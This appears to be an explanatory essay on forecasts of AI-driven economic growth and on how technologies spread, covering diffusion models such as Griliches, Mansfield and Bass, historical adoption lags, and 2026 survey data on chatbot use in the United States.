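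Most forecasters expect much slower growth than either side of the bet discusses. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, unusually accurate forecasters and the general public each had a median forecast of 2.5 percent annual growth. Government and private forecasters usually expect about 2 percent in the medium run. The employees' figure is surprising because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, speaks of 10 to 15 percent. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, reports that in the fastest scenarios growth could reach levels not seen since the Second World War.

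In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some of the economists gave one reason to doubt explosive growth as the fact that no developed economy had ever sustained double-digit growth. This is weak evidence, since no economy had sustained 2 percent growth per head before industrialisation. Their stronger reason is that power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build, however intelligent the machines are.

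### Productivity so far

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the 1.4 percent average of the previous decade. He interpreted this as the first returns on earlier investment in AI, but cautioned that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm this.

Other economists were not yet convinced in the autumn of 2026. The Adam Smith Institute's *We don’t believe the productivity numbers about AI* quotes Torsten Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, who sees the AI boom in investment and share prices but not in the productivity statistics. In late November, Wolfers (2026), in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt*, was also still waiting for a productivity boom. One strong year cannot settle the question, because productivity growth often changes by a percentage point or more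 from year to year, and output per hour can rise when firms cut staff, without any new technology.

The Adam Smith Institute argues that economic statistics miss the value of free services. A few hundred engineers provide telephone calls for billions of people through messaging apps, and the official figures include the engineers' hours but no output from the calls. Gains from AI may be missing from the figures in the same way. The argument is weaker for AI that firms buy by the token, because the figures include those sales. Free services could still make people much better off without producing an economic singularity, which is defined in terms of measured output.

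Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, told the Kent Clark Center, which polls economists, that early productivity figures would probably understate AI's true effect and later ones overstate it. This happens when firms spend years reorganising around a new technology, because reorganising takes up working hours but adds little to measured output.

In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that AI has helped most with coding, yet the total pay of software engineers (their number times their wages) has not noticeably risen. He thinks it should have risen if AI had made them much more productive. That depends on Quiggin's elasticity of demand. If customers want only a little more software when it becomes cheaper, or if AI replaces engineers instead of helping them, total pay could stay flat or fall even if productivity rose sharply. It is harder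 to answer Hanson's broader point that the world needs only so much mathematics, and that great skill at mathematics and coding may do little for most other jobs.

If productivity kept growing by 2.7 percent a year instead of 1.4, output per hour after five years would be about 6.5 percent higher than on the old trend. That gap would be hard to attribute to one unusual year. It would still not be a sign of explosive growth, because American productivity grew about as fast in the decade after 1995, while firms were adopting computers and the internet, and then slowed again.

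## How a new technology spreads

An invention raises output only when people use it, and at first very few people do. The share of people who have adopted a technology usually follows an S-curve. The several explanations for that shape differ about what holds people back, and therefore about whether cheaper and better products would speed up adoption.

### Hybrid corn

In *Hybrid Corn*, the economist Zvi Griliches (1957) fitted S-curves to the spread of hybrid corn across the United States. Breeders make hybrid corn by crossing inbred lines, and it yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than older varieties. Farmers began planting it on a large scale in the early 1930s. Griliches summarized the differences between areas with three numbers: the date when the curve started, its speed and its ceiling.

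In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) counted an area as having started to adopt hybrid corn once farmers planted a tenth of its corn with hybrid seed. Parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936, and parts of Alabama only after 1948. He warned against blaming southern farmers for the delay. A hybrid suits a particular climate and growing season, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region, and good hybrids for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies also went first where they expected the largest profits. The main breakthrough came in Connecticut, but commercial development began in the Corn Belt, which had the most customers.

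Once farmers could buy good hybrid corn seed, how quickly they adopted it depended largely on how much they stood to gain. A 15 percent improvement adds nine bushels an acre on land that yields 60, but only three on land that yields 20. Farmers in high-yielding Iowa went from 10 to 90 percent hybrid corn faster than farmers in Alabama. Yields and corn acreage per farm explained much of the difference in speed between areas.

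The same two measures explained much of the difference in ceilings. By 1959, farmers in most of the Corn Belt planted almost only hybrids. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, the hybrid share had levelled off at 30 to 60 percent, because hybrid seed was profitable only on irrigated or better land.

Rural sociologists objected that Griliches's explanation left out how well the new seed fitted farmers' habits and whom they talked to. Griliches replied that these things affect profitability, so the two explanations did not really conflict. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, points out that Griliches had stretched "profitability" to cover everything. Griliches had also conceded that poor land and poor farmers usually went together, which made it hard to tell which slowed adoption. The dry western areas supported his view, since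 farmers there adopted slowly even though they were not especially poor.

The study did not explain why farmers who would gain from hybrids didn't all switch as soon as the seed was available. Procrastination would not produce an S-curve, because if everyone heard about the seed on the same day and got round to buying it at their own pace, the number of new buyers would be highest at the start and fall each year after that. Young (2016) proves in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* that this holds for any mixture of prompt and slow people.

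### Learning from people who already have it

The economist Edwin Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, studied how twelve innovations spread among firms in four industries. He argued that firms hold back because they lack information, and that they learn from firms that already use the technology. This is the contagion account, because adoption spreads like an infection. If F is the share that has adopted, then

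dF/dt = nF(1 − F)

where n is a constant. When people meet at random, F(1 − F) is proportional to the chance that one of them has the technology and the other doesn't. Early on, there are few adopters to learn from, and later there are few people left to persuade. The result is a logistic curve. Mansfield found that n was larger for more profitable innovations and smaller for those that required a large investment.

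New practices can spread by contagion without prices. In *Innovation and Diffusion*, Hall (2004) describes a young macaque in Japan that washed a muddy sweet potato in a stream in 1953. Within ten years most of its group did the same, and by 1983 all of them did.

Contagion needs somebody to catch the idea in the first place. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass added a source of influence from outside the group, such as advertising, to get

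dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here p measures the outside influence and q the influence of earlier adopters. The expression p + qF is the rate at which people who haven't yet adopted do so, and it rises as F rises. If q is zero, adoption is fastest at the start and there is no S-curve. If p is zero, the equation becomes Mansfield's, and adoption can't start unless someone has already adopted. Bass tested his model on eleven consumer durables in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), and it predicted the size and timing of their peak sales well.

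If no one has adopted the technology at the start, half the population has adopted it after ln(2 + q/p)/(p + q) years. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, this is ln(14.67)/0.41, or about 6.6 years. These are ordinary values. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of lecture notes, gives an average q of between 0.38 and 0.53 in published studies.

| Values | Years to 10 percent | Years to 50 percent | Years to 90 percent |
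|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.03, q = 0.38 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 11.8 |
| q doubled to 0.76 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| p doubled to 0.06 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 9.6 |

Doubling q, the strength of word of mouth, shortens the time to 50 percent adoption by less than half, because word of mouth does little until there are enough users to spread it. Doubling the outside influence helps most at the start. A company that advertises heavily can win its first customers quickly, but the last 40 percent will still depend mainly on what earlier customers tell them.

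### People for whom it isn't worth it yet

The economic historian Paul David thought that many people who haven't adopted a technology know about it and are right to wait. His example was the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine that cut grain. It saved harvest labour, but it cost the same on a small farm as on a large one, so it paid only above a certain acreage. When the machine improved in the 1840s and became cheaper relative to the labour it saved, smaller farms could profitably buy it too. Hall adds that Britain's small fields, divided by hedgerows, delayed the reaper's adoption there.

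In the threshold account, people differ in what a technology is worth to them, and each buys when the price falls below that value. Suppose the median household would pay up to $200 for a new appliance, and the share willing to pay a price of P dollars is 1/(1 + (P/200)²). The price starts at $1,000 and falls by 20 percent a year.

| Year | Price | Share of households that own it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 4 percent |
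| 4 | $410 | 19 percent |
| 8 | $168 | 59 percent |
| 12 | $69 | 89 percent |

This is also a logistic curve, although nobody in the example learns from anyone else. Ownership rises slowly at first because few households value the appliance at close to $1,000. It speeds up as the price falls through the range at which most households value the appliance, then slows when few households are left to buy one.

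David showed that the steepness of such a curve depends on how fast the price falls and how much households differ. If the price fell twice as fast, the whole curve would take half the time. If households were more alike, adoption would be faster once it began, even with the same price trend. He suspected that Mansfield's results also partly reflected thresholds, because they came largely from innovations that needed expensive equipment, which suits big firms best.

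The two accounts are compatible, and most real cases probably involve both. Late in life Griliches told interviewers that some unused technology isn't profitable at existing costs, while some is new and still spreading. The difference matters for policy because a government that sends experts to explain a machine will help a farmer who has never heard of it, but will waste the time of one whose farm is too small to use it profitably.

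### Waiting for a better version, or for other people

Even someone who would profit from a technology today may do better by buying it next year. Hall stresses that the choice is usually between adopting now and adopting later, because buyers can rarely recover the money and effort they have spent. When buyers are uncertain about a technology, waiting is valuable because they could learn that it is a mistake before they commit to it.

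David and the economist Trond Olsen analyzed the case in which buyers know that a machine will get cheaper. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and would save a firm $20,000 a year. By waiting a year, the firm loses $20,000 in savings but avoids $5,000 in interest and pays a lower price. If the price falls by 10 percent a year, waiting gains $15,000, which is less than the lost savings, so the firm should buy now. If the price falls by 30 percent a year, waiting gains $35,000, so the firm should wait. After two years, the machine costs $49,000 and another year's delay would gain only $17,150, so the firm should buy it then.

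Faster progress can therefore delay a purchase that would already pay for itself. The effect is weak for a technology that people rent by the month, since they can move to a better version when it arrives, unless switching means retraining staff or rewriting software.

Waiting for a lower price can also be self-defeating when manufacturers cut costs only through experience, because the price then falls only when people buy. David and Olsen found that adoption in this case could stop before reaching the whole population, or never begin, even though the technology would have spread if something had pushed adoption past a critical level.

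Some technologies, such as telephones and messaging apps, are more useful the more people have them. Economists call this a network effect. Hall cites a study of cash machines, which found that banks with more branches adopted them sooner, even after allowing for the banks' overall size, apparently because customers valued a larger network. Buyers choosing between the VHS and Betamax video formats wanted the one with more films, and VHS's early lead in recording time helped it become the standard.

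Network effects can stop adoption partway. Suppose an office of 100 people gets a new messaging app. Ten will use it regardless of what others do, ten more will join once ten people use it, another ten once twenty do, and so on until everybody has joined. But if the ten who would have joined at thirty users wait for forty instead, adoption stops at thirty, although the average number of users that people require has risen only from 45 to 46. Young shows that this can happen whenever people wait for a certain share of others. A company looking only at the final figures might conclude that 70 percent of the office disliked the app, when they were waiting for more people to use it.

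### What a fitted curve leaves open

An S-curve alone does not show which of these causes produced it. Young found some tests that work even when people differ in unknown ways. If contagion is the only cause, adoption cannot speed up after half the population has adopted. If people instead wait for good evidence of how the technology works for others, adoption slows slightly at the very beginning before it speeds up. Adoption of hybrid corn accelerated strongly from the start, but farmers see results only once a year, and Young shows that this delay can remove the early slowdown. If falling prices drive adoption, the curve can take almost any shape.

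The tests need very good data. Young drew an S-curve that no contagion model could produce next to one from a simple contagion model, and the two were nearly identical.

Combining data from different places also distorts the adoption curve. David noted that a national curve for hybrid corn would rise more gradually than the curves of many individual states, because it would mix areas that started years apart. A reader of the national figures could easily conclude that farmers were slow to decide, when in fact suitable seed had reached some areas late.

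The hardest thing to predict is the level at which adoption will stop growing. Suppose two products each start with 1 percent of households and follow logistic curves with the same growth constant of 0.5 a year. One levels off at 40 percent and the other at 80. After four years they have reached 6.4 and 6.8 percent, a difference that most surveys would miss. After fifteen years they have reached 39 and 77 percent.

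Models like Bass's do not solve this. According to the lecture notes, they tend to set the ceiling too low, and stable estimates require data that include the peak in sales. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, the peak comes after 6.2 years, when 46 percent of the eventual buyers have already bought and the forecast is of little use. *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 earlier applications and showed how to combine them with the first data on a new product. This gives a reasonable starting guess for p and q, but its accuracy depends on how closely the new product resembles the old ones.

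The ceiling can also move. Griliches wrote that his ceilings would change with better hybrids and better markets for corn. In the threshold account, the ceiling is the share of people for whom the technology is worth buying at its lowest price so far, so another price cut or a better version raises it. If adoption levels off at 40 percent, a forecaster cannot tell from the curve whether the other 60 percent will never want the product or would buy a cheaper or better version.

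### Innovators and laggards

The sociologist Everett Rogers did the most to popularise the study of how innovations spread, through his book *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962. He sorted people into five categories by how early they adopt, assuming that adoption times follow a bell curve, and described the typical member of each category. The last column shows his percentages applied to the Bass example with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38.

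| Category | Share of adopters | Rogers's description | When they adopt in the Bass example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5 percent | venturesome | first 0.7 years |
| Early adopters | 13.5 percent | respectable | up to 3.1 years |
| Early majority | 34 percent | deliberate | up to 6.6 years |
| Late majority | 34 percent | skeptical | up to 10.5 years |
| Laggards | 16 percent | traditional | after 10.5 years |

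In the Bass example, everyone who has not yet adopted has the same chance of adopting at any moment, so luck alone decides who adopts last. The adopter categories would still label the last 16 percent as laggards, because the percentages are part of the definition. Surveys may find that late adopters differ from early ones, but the categories are not evidence of this. They also leave out people who never adopt.

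The word "laggard" also implies that late adopters are at fault, which critics call individual-blame bias. An Alabama farmer who planted hybrid corn in 1949 may have bought it as soon as he could get a variety that suited his land, and David's small farmers were right not to buy a reaper. Critics also describe a related pro-innovation bias, the assumption that everyone ought to adopt the new thing. Hall notes that Rogers, like many others, implicitly assumed that the innovation was better than what it replaced and that neither technology changed as the new one spread. Old technologies often improve under competition. Sailing ships became much more productive in the nineteenth century, which may have slowed the switch to steam. Rogers discussed both biases in later editions of his book.

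His list of five attributes that help an innovation spread has held up better:

- relative advantage, or how much better it is than what people use now;
- compatibility with their habits, values and existing equipment;
- complexity, which slows adoption;
- trialability, or how easily people can test it on a small scale;
- observability, or how easily they can judge the results.

Hybrid corn did well on several of these attributes. Farmers could plant a few acres with it and compare them with the rest, and almost none planted their whole crop with hybrids in the first year. Hall points out that economists have their own names for most of the list. Advantage and complexity are largely benefits and costs, while trialability and observability determine how uncertain a buyer is. The list has no weights for the attributes, so it is more useful for explaining why one product spread slowly than for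 predicting how fast another will spread.

### What cheaper and better products would speed up

Suppose a small hospital is considering an AI system that reads X-rays. A lower price would help if the managers already trusted the system and lacked only the money. If price were the only obstacle for every hospital, and none of them waited for the next version, a price that fell twice as fast would halve the time adoption took.

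The price of the system may be a small part of the cost, however. Hall cites Brynjolfsson's estimate that the full cost of adopting a new computer system in a firm is about ten times the cost of the hardware. The rest goes on things such as training and reorganising work, so halving the price of the hardware would reduce the total by only 5 percent. Similarly, corn farmers who switched to hybrids often needed more fertiliser, more water and better weed control. A better product reduces these costs only if it fits more easily into the way people already work, or takes over some of the reorganising itself.

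People can also come to trust a product faster when it is a bigger improvement. Griliches observed that farmers recognised large improvements sooner than small ones, because yields vary with weather and soil, which makes small gains harder to see. As a rule of thumb, an improvement twice as large can be detected in a quarter as many trials. But each trial of a new seed still took a full season, and a hospital may have to wait months to learn whether a patient whose scan was classified as clear was in fact healthy. Frequent new versions could also make trust slower to build, since evidence about last year's system applies only partly to this year's.

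People also want to hear from someone they know before they try a new technology. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that farm managers usually first learned of an innovation from the mass media, but relied on friends and neighbours when they were ready to try it. News of a better product can reach every hospital in a day, but colleagues can recommend it only after they have used it.

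Suppose trust spreads as in the Bass example, and the price falls twice as fast as in the appliance example. After eight years, the price is low enough for 98 percent of buyers, but only 65 percent trust the product. A further price cut could not raise adoption above 65 percent that year unless it also led more people to trust the product.

Lower prices do even less to change habits and rules. Mansfield found that innovations spread more slowly when they require new kinds of behaviour or the cooperation of several organisations. Some local branches of the American painters' union refused to use spray guns, and a cheaper spray gun would not have answered their objection. A hospital may need approval from a regulator, an insurer and its own doctors before it uses a new technology. Stronger evidence would make each of them easier to convince, but how quickly they decide also depends on their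 procedures and how many reviewers they have.

Rules can also make adoption very fast. Hall notes that it matters whether individuals or a central authority make the decision. If the hospital's managers required every radiologist to use the system from Monday, adoption would be complete that day. But neither the order nor a lower price would ensure that the radiologists paid attention to its readings, which is a matter of intensity of use.

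## Whether new technologies are taken up faster than old ones

Many people believe that each new technology reaches the public sooner than the last, although trust, habits and rules can slow adoption even while invention speeds up. In a lecture published in 2006, Kurzweil said that the telephone took half a century to reach a quarter of Americans and the World Wide Web took seven years. He presented this as evidence that the "paradigm shift rate" is accelerating. His definition of that rate combines how fast people introduce new ways of doing things with how fast they adopt new technologies.

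*The Economist* drew a chart from Kurzweil's data, and DeSilver (2014) shared it with Pew Research Center readers in *Chart of the Week* as evidence of an "ever-accelerating rate of technology adoption". The claim could mean that countries start using new inventions sooner, or that most people in a country use them sooner. The evidence that countries start sooner is much stronger.

### Two centuries of adoption lags

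Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in transport, telecommunications, computing, health care, steel and electricity across 166 countries over the last two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that this lag was shorter for newer technologies.

Few countries recorded the year when someone first used a telephone or a tractor, so Comin and Hobijn inferred it from later growth. In their model, new versions of a technology keep appearing, and the first few that a country adopts increase its use of the technology much more than later ones do. Use therefore grows very fast at first, then settles towards a steady trend. If growth is still slowing sharply, the country must have started using the technology recently. In a later form of the model, growth above the trend is inversely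 proportional to the years since the technology arrived, so it is ten times larger after five years than after fifty.

In a 2008 draft of the paper, Comin and Hobijn reported that the method gave precise and plausible lags for only about two-thirds of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology they tried. Those lags averaged 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39 years, and differences between technologies explained much more of the variation than differences between countries. Lags shortened throughout the two centuries studied, starting long before computers or post-war globalisation.

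*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended the work, using 25 technologies and 139 countries, and found an average adoption lag of 42 years.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Spindles for spinning cotton | 1779 | 130 years |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years |
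| Cars | 1885 | 36 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |

The most recent entries in the table probably exaggerate the trend. A country that first used the internet forty years after 1983 would have done so in 2023, too late for data that ended many years earlier. The data can therefore include only short lags for recent technologies. This can't explain the fall from 130 years to 36, since the data cover more than a century after the invention of the car. The shortening is real, but the six-year figure for the internet is not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

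The shortening is also slow. Across all countries, the adoption lag falls by about 1.1 percent for each year later that a technology was invented, so it halves roughly every 65 years. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every ten years. Adoption lags support the direction of his claim, but they are shortening at less than a sixth of the speed he estimated.

A newer study gives him only weak support. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the data to 31 technologies. For those invented after 1990, lags fell by 5.7 percent a year, which would halve them every twelve years. But the only such technologies in the data are three generations of mobile phone network (2G, 3G and 4G). Operators could often put the equipment for a new generation on masts they already had,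 so these are closer to upgrades than to separate inventions.

Fink and colleagues also count the lag from different stages of a technology's development. For 4G they count from the first commercial service, in Norway in 2009, and the average lag is 2 years. For solar power they count from a silicon cell made at Bell Labs in 1954, and the lag is 56 years. For electric cars they count from a General Motors prototype of 1973, and the lag is 37 years. People were already driving electric cars in 1900, however, and counting from then would make the lag 110 years. Some of the apparent gap between digital and green technology comes from counting one from its commercial launch and the other from the laboratory.

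### Early arrival and thin use

An adoption lag ends when a country starts using a technology, even if only a few offices in the capital have it. Comin and Mestieri therefore also estimated intensity of use, which is how much of the technology a country uses after adjusting for the size of its economy. It reflects both how many people and firms use the technology and how much each of them uses it.

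On average, non-Western countries used technologies about half as intensively as Western ones (47 percent). Over the two centuries the two groups moved closer together in when they started and further apart in how much they used. The estimated trends imply the following figures for a typical technology of each date:

| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag in other countries | Intensity of use outside the West, compared with the West |
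|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55 percent |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37 percent |
| 1980 | 11 years | 15 years | 25 percent |

The gap in adoption lags between Western and other countries shrank from 42 years to 4, while other countries' use of the technologies relative to Western countries fell by more than half. Comin and Mestieri calculated that together, these trends can account for about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between the two groups since 1820. Lags mattered most in the nineteenth century and intensity of use in the twentieth. Dates of first use alone would wrongly suggest that the world was becoming more equal.

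*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, an earlier paper by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, seems to contradict this. It found that countries' levels of use of a given technology converge by about 4 percent a year, and three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. Both findings can be true. Countries that adopt a technology late, such as the telephone, catch up over the decades, but the level of use they settle at, relative to rich countries, can still be lower for computers than it was for steamships.

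Fink and colleagues found the same divergence for technologies invented before 1990, but a reversal for later ones. By their estimate, developing economies use 4G about 35 percent more intensively than advanced ones. However, their figures for mobile networks count everyone who lives within range of a signal, including people without phones. The reversal is therefore encouraging evidence about where companies have built networks, but it doesn't measure how much people use them.

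### American homes

The popular claim of faster adoption is mostly about American households, and the familiar chart shows steeper adoption curves for newer technologies. Electricity spread slowly at first. By 1907, 25 years after Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York, only 8 percent of American homes had it. Private companies rarely ran lines more than a mile or two beyond a town, so most farm families could not have bought electricity at an ordinary price. Even in 1940, after several years of a federal programme to connect them, only a quarter of farms had power.

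The telephone spread even more slowly, taking about 80 years to go from early use to near-saturation, according to DataHub's *Technology Adoption Rates in the United States*. Many families gave up their telephones during the Depression. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Housing Units—Historical Trends for Selected Characteristics* (2003) reports that 78.5 percent of occupied homes had a telephone in 1960 and 97.6 percent in 2000.

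Television spread far faster, from about 10 percent of Americans living in a home with a set in 1950 to nearly 80 percent in 1960. By then almost every house had the electricity a set needed. The internet reached about 2 percent of Americans in 1994 and 28 percent in 1999. According to DataHub, smartphones reached a majority in about a decade.

These curves were not all measured in the same way. The best-known collection, Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies* (2017), combines more than fifteen sources, including histories of household appliances, television ratings, surveys of individuals, and studies of container shipping and central banks. Counting households instead of people can change the result a great deal. If one person in every family of four used the internet, 100 percent of households would use it but only 25 percent of people.

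### Restarting the clock

In the late 1990s, a more precise version of the claim spread internationally: radio had taken 38 years to reach 50 million users, television 13 and the internet 4. *The Internet as Hyperbole* (Hannemyr, 2003) traced these numbers to a graph in a 1997 report by the bank Morgan Stanley. A US government report put the graph into a sentence, and a European Commission report, newspapers, parliamentary speeches and scholarly books then repeated the claim. People applied the same three numbers to America, to Asia and to the whole world.

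The graph showed about 50 million American radio listeners in 1960, or 28 percent of the population. Hannemyr's count for that year, based mainly on census data, is 149 million. He found that radio, television and the internet each reached 50 million Americans in under ten years.

Measuring the time taken to reach a fixed number of users also makes later technologies look faster, because the population grows. Fifty million users were about 41 percent of Americans when radio reached that number and 18 percent when the internet did. Kurzweil's benchmark of a quarter of the population avoids this problem, but the result still depends on which year is counted as the technology's start. Dividing Hannemyr's figures by the population gives about 1998 as the year the internet reached a quarter of Americans.

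| If the internet began with... | Years to reach a quarter of Americans |
|---|---|
| the invention of packet switching, its basic method of sending data (1964) | 34 |
| the first network to use it, ARPANET (1969) | 29 |
| the Internet Protocol (1983) | 15 |
| the first companies selling access to the public (1989) | 9 |
| the release of the Web outside the laboratory where it began (1991) | 7 |
| Mosaic, the browser that made the Web easy to use (1993) | 5 |

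All these dates are defensible. Counting from 1991 gives Kurzweil's seven years, while the US government report counted from 1993. A comparison is fair only if the other technologies are counted from the same stage of development. In 1876, when the telephone existed in a Boston workshop, it was at about the same stage as ARPANET, or an earlier one.

Hannemyr measured adoption from the date when each technology settled into the form that the public came to know. For radio this was 1920, when the first public station opened, although Oliver Lodge had demonstrated wireless telegraphy in 1894. For television it was 1945, when American factories began making sets after the war. Measuring all four technologies from both kinds of starting date gives very different results from Kurzweil's chart.

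| Technology | Reached a quarter of Americans in about | Years since an early patent or working version | Years since it opened to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1910 | 34 | 32 |
| Radio | 1927 | 33 | 7 |
| Television | 1952 | 41 | 7 |
| Internet | 1998 | 29 | 9 |

The dates are estimated from figures five years apart and could be wrong by a year or two. The telephone's date could be wrong by more, because early records did not separate homes from businesses. But no plausible correction would produce steady acceleration. Adoption of the four technologies took 29 to 41 years from their early versions, with little trend. Measured from when each opened to the public, adoption sped up greatly between the telephone and radio but not in the seventy years after that.

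The internet also had a head start, with about 400,000 American users in 1989, mostly at universities, whereas the other technologies began with almost none. In 1994 and 1995, online services such as America Online and CompuServe connected their existing subscribers, around 8 million people, to the internet. Many of them joined without buying anything new.

Smartphones appear to have spread faster than any of the four if counted from Apple's iPhone in 2007, since a majority of American adults owned a smartphone by 2013. But IBM had sold a telephone with a touchscreen and email in 1994. Most smartphone buyers were also replacing a mobile phone and using a network that already existed.

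### Generative AI

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) puts chatbot use among American adults at 33 percent in 2024 and 49 percent in February 2026, but the survey question changed between those dates. In 2024 Pew asked people whether they had ever used a chatbot, which includes anyone who tried one once and gave up. In 2026 it asked whether they ever use one, which suggests a continuing habit. If people took the wording literally, the true rise was larger than 16 points.

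Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 24 percent of adults use chatbots every day, and only 4 percent use them almost constantly. In the same survey, 60 percent said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results. Whether those people have adopted AI depends on how adoption is defined, since search engines display the summaries automatically.

Other pollsters get higher figures. Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* (2026) reports that 64 percent of adults had used an AI tool in the past month around the turn of the year. The company calls this the fastest adoption on record for a major consumer technology, about twice as fast as television in the 1950s and four times as fast as mobile phones in the 1990s. PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026) reports an Edison Research survey in which weekly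 use rose from 52 percent in February to 65 percent in May.

Edison's February figure for weekly use is higher than Pew's figure for any use in the same month. Everyone who uses AI weekly also counts as a user, so the difference must come from the questions or the people polled. The 13-point rise Edison found over three months is too large to be sampling error in two surveys of about 1,000 people each, but Ipsos' *Generative AI use is getting more mainstream in America* (2026) found frequent use flat since November 2025, at a little under six in ten.

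Ipsos counted only people who said they were familiar with AI tools. If that group grew from 70 to 80 percent of adults and 58 percent of it still used the tools frequently, frequent users would rise from 41 to 46 percent of all adults, but the Ipsos figure would not change.

These surveys give different levels of AI use, but in all of them AI is well ahead of older technologies if adoption is measured from the release of ChatGPT. Five years after opening to the public, radio was in the homes of about 15 percent of Americans, television 10 percent and the internet 2 percent. After three years and three months, 24 percent of adults used chatbots daily, so AI's adoption is still the fastest when people who tried a chatbot only once are excluded.

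Chatbots' lead over older technologies shrinks if the count starts before their public launch. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and chatbots took nearly nine years from then to reach half of American adults. Radio reached 45 percent of the population and television 48 percent ten years after each opened to the public. Counting from 2017 understates AI's speed, since a published design is not yet a product, but it shows how much of the lead depends on counting from one launch date.

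*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, found that generative AI had spread faster overall than the personal computer or the internet, but at work it had spread only about as fast as the personal computer. The economists surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 and measured each technology's spread from the release of its first mass-market product. Stanford University's AI Index report also found that AI had spread faster than the personal computer and the internet, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Adoption Outpaced The PC & Internet*.

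The result for work is more informative because the difference in cost mattered less to users there. An early personal computer for the home cost a family well over a thousand dollars, whereas a chatbot is free and runs on a phone or computer the family already has. At work, the employer paid for the computer, and AI's lead over the personal computer disappeared.

A product that runs on equipment people already have can spread in record time. In July 2023 Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, signed up 100 million people in five days, because anyone with an Instagram account could join in a few taps. Few people would call this the fastest technological change in history. Chatbots are far more novel than Threads, but they spread through the same phones and app stores, and AI's adoption times do not count the years it took for those to become common.

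### Paying for it and using it at work

Adoption is much lower when measured by payment. Illingworth (2026), in *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It*, reports that PNC Bank found from its own card data that about 2 percent of American households pay for an AI subscription. Bank of America found that about 3 percent of its customers do. In the PNC data, roughly 25 percent of households pay for streaming and 5 percent spend money on sports betting.

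Household subscriptions to AI are growing quickly, by about 155 percent in a year on PNC's figures. If that continued, they would reach 7 or 8 percent of households five years after ChatGPT's launch. That would be slower than radio, which reached 15 percent of Americans within five years, and television, which reached 10 percent, even though families had to buy or build a receiver.

Low household spending on chatbots is weak evidence that people don't value them. Illingworth notes that the free versions are good enough for many daily users. Both banks also looked only at their own customers, and household data leave out subscriptions that employers buy. The figures are better evidence about who funds the technology. Kurzweil expects a feedback loop in which better technology attracts more spending. If most households never pay, that spending has to come from businesses, advertisers or investors.

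Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports a Gallup poll of 23,717 American employees, in which the share using AI at work rose steadily from 21 percent in mid-2023 to 50 percent in February 2026. Only 13 percent used it daily. In Pew's survey that month, 38 percent of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work.

| Measure in the United States | Share |
|---|---|
| Adults who used an AI platform in the past week (Edison, May 2026) | 65 percent |
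| Adults who used an AI tool in the past month (Verasight, around January 2026) | 64 percent |
| Employees who use AI in their work (Gallup, February 2026) | 50 percent |
| Adults who use chatbots (Pew, February 2026) | 49 percent |
| Adults who use chatbots daily (Pew, February 2026) | 24 percent |
| Employees who use AI in their work daily (Gallup, February 2026) | 13 percent |
| Households paying for an AI subscription (PNC and Bank of America, 2026) | 2 to 3 percent |

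Official statistics on firms show lower AI use than polls of employees do. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024. These figures include older techniques such as image recognition, which firms were using years before ChatGPT, so they do not show that generative AI spread at record speed.

AI adoption rates can differ widely depending on whether they count firms or employees. Suppose a town has one bank with 900 staff and nine workshops with ten staff each. If the bank uses AI and the workshops don't, 10 percent of firms have adopted it, but those firms employ 91 percent of the workers. Firm figures can also miss employees' own use, as when half the staff of a workshop use free chatbots on their own phones but the owner, who has bought nothing, tells the statistics office that the firm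 does not use AI.

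## Who adopts first and who adopts last

Half of American adults use chatbots, including 66 percent of those under 30 and 23 percent of those aged 65 and over. Ray Kurzweil expects such gaps to be short-lived, but researchers who study inequality in media and technology expect them to persist in new forms.

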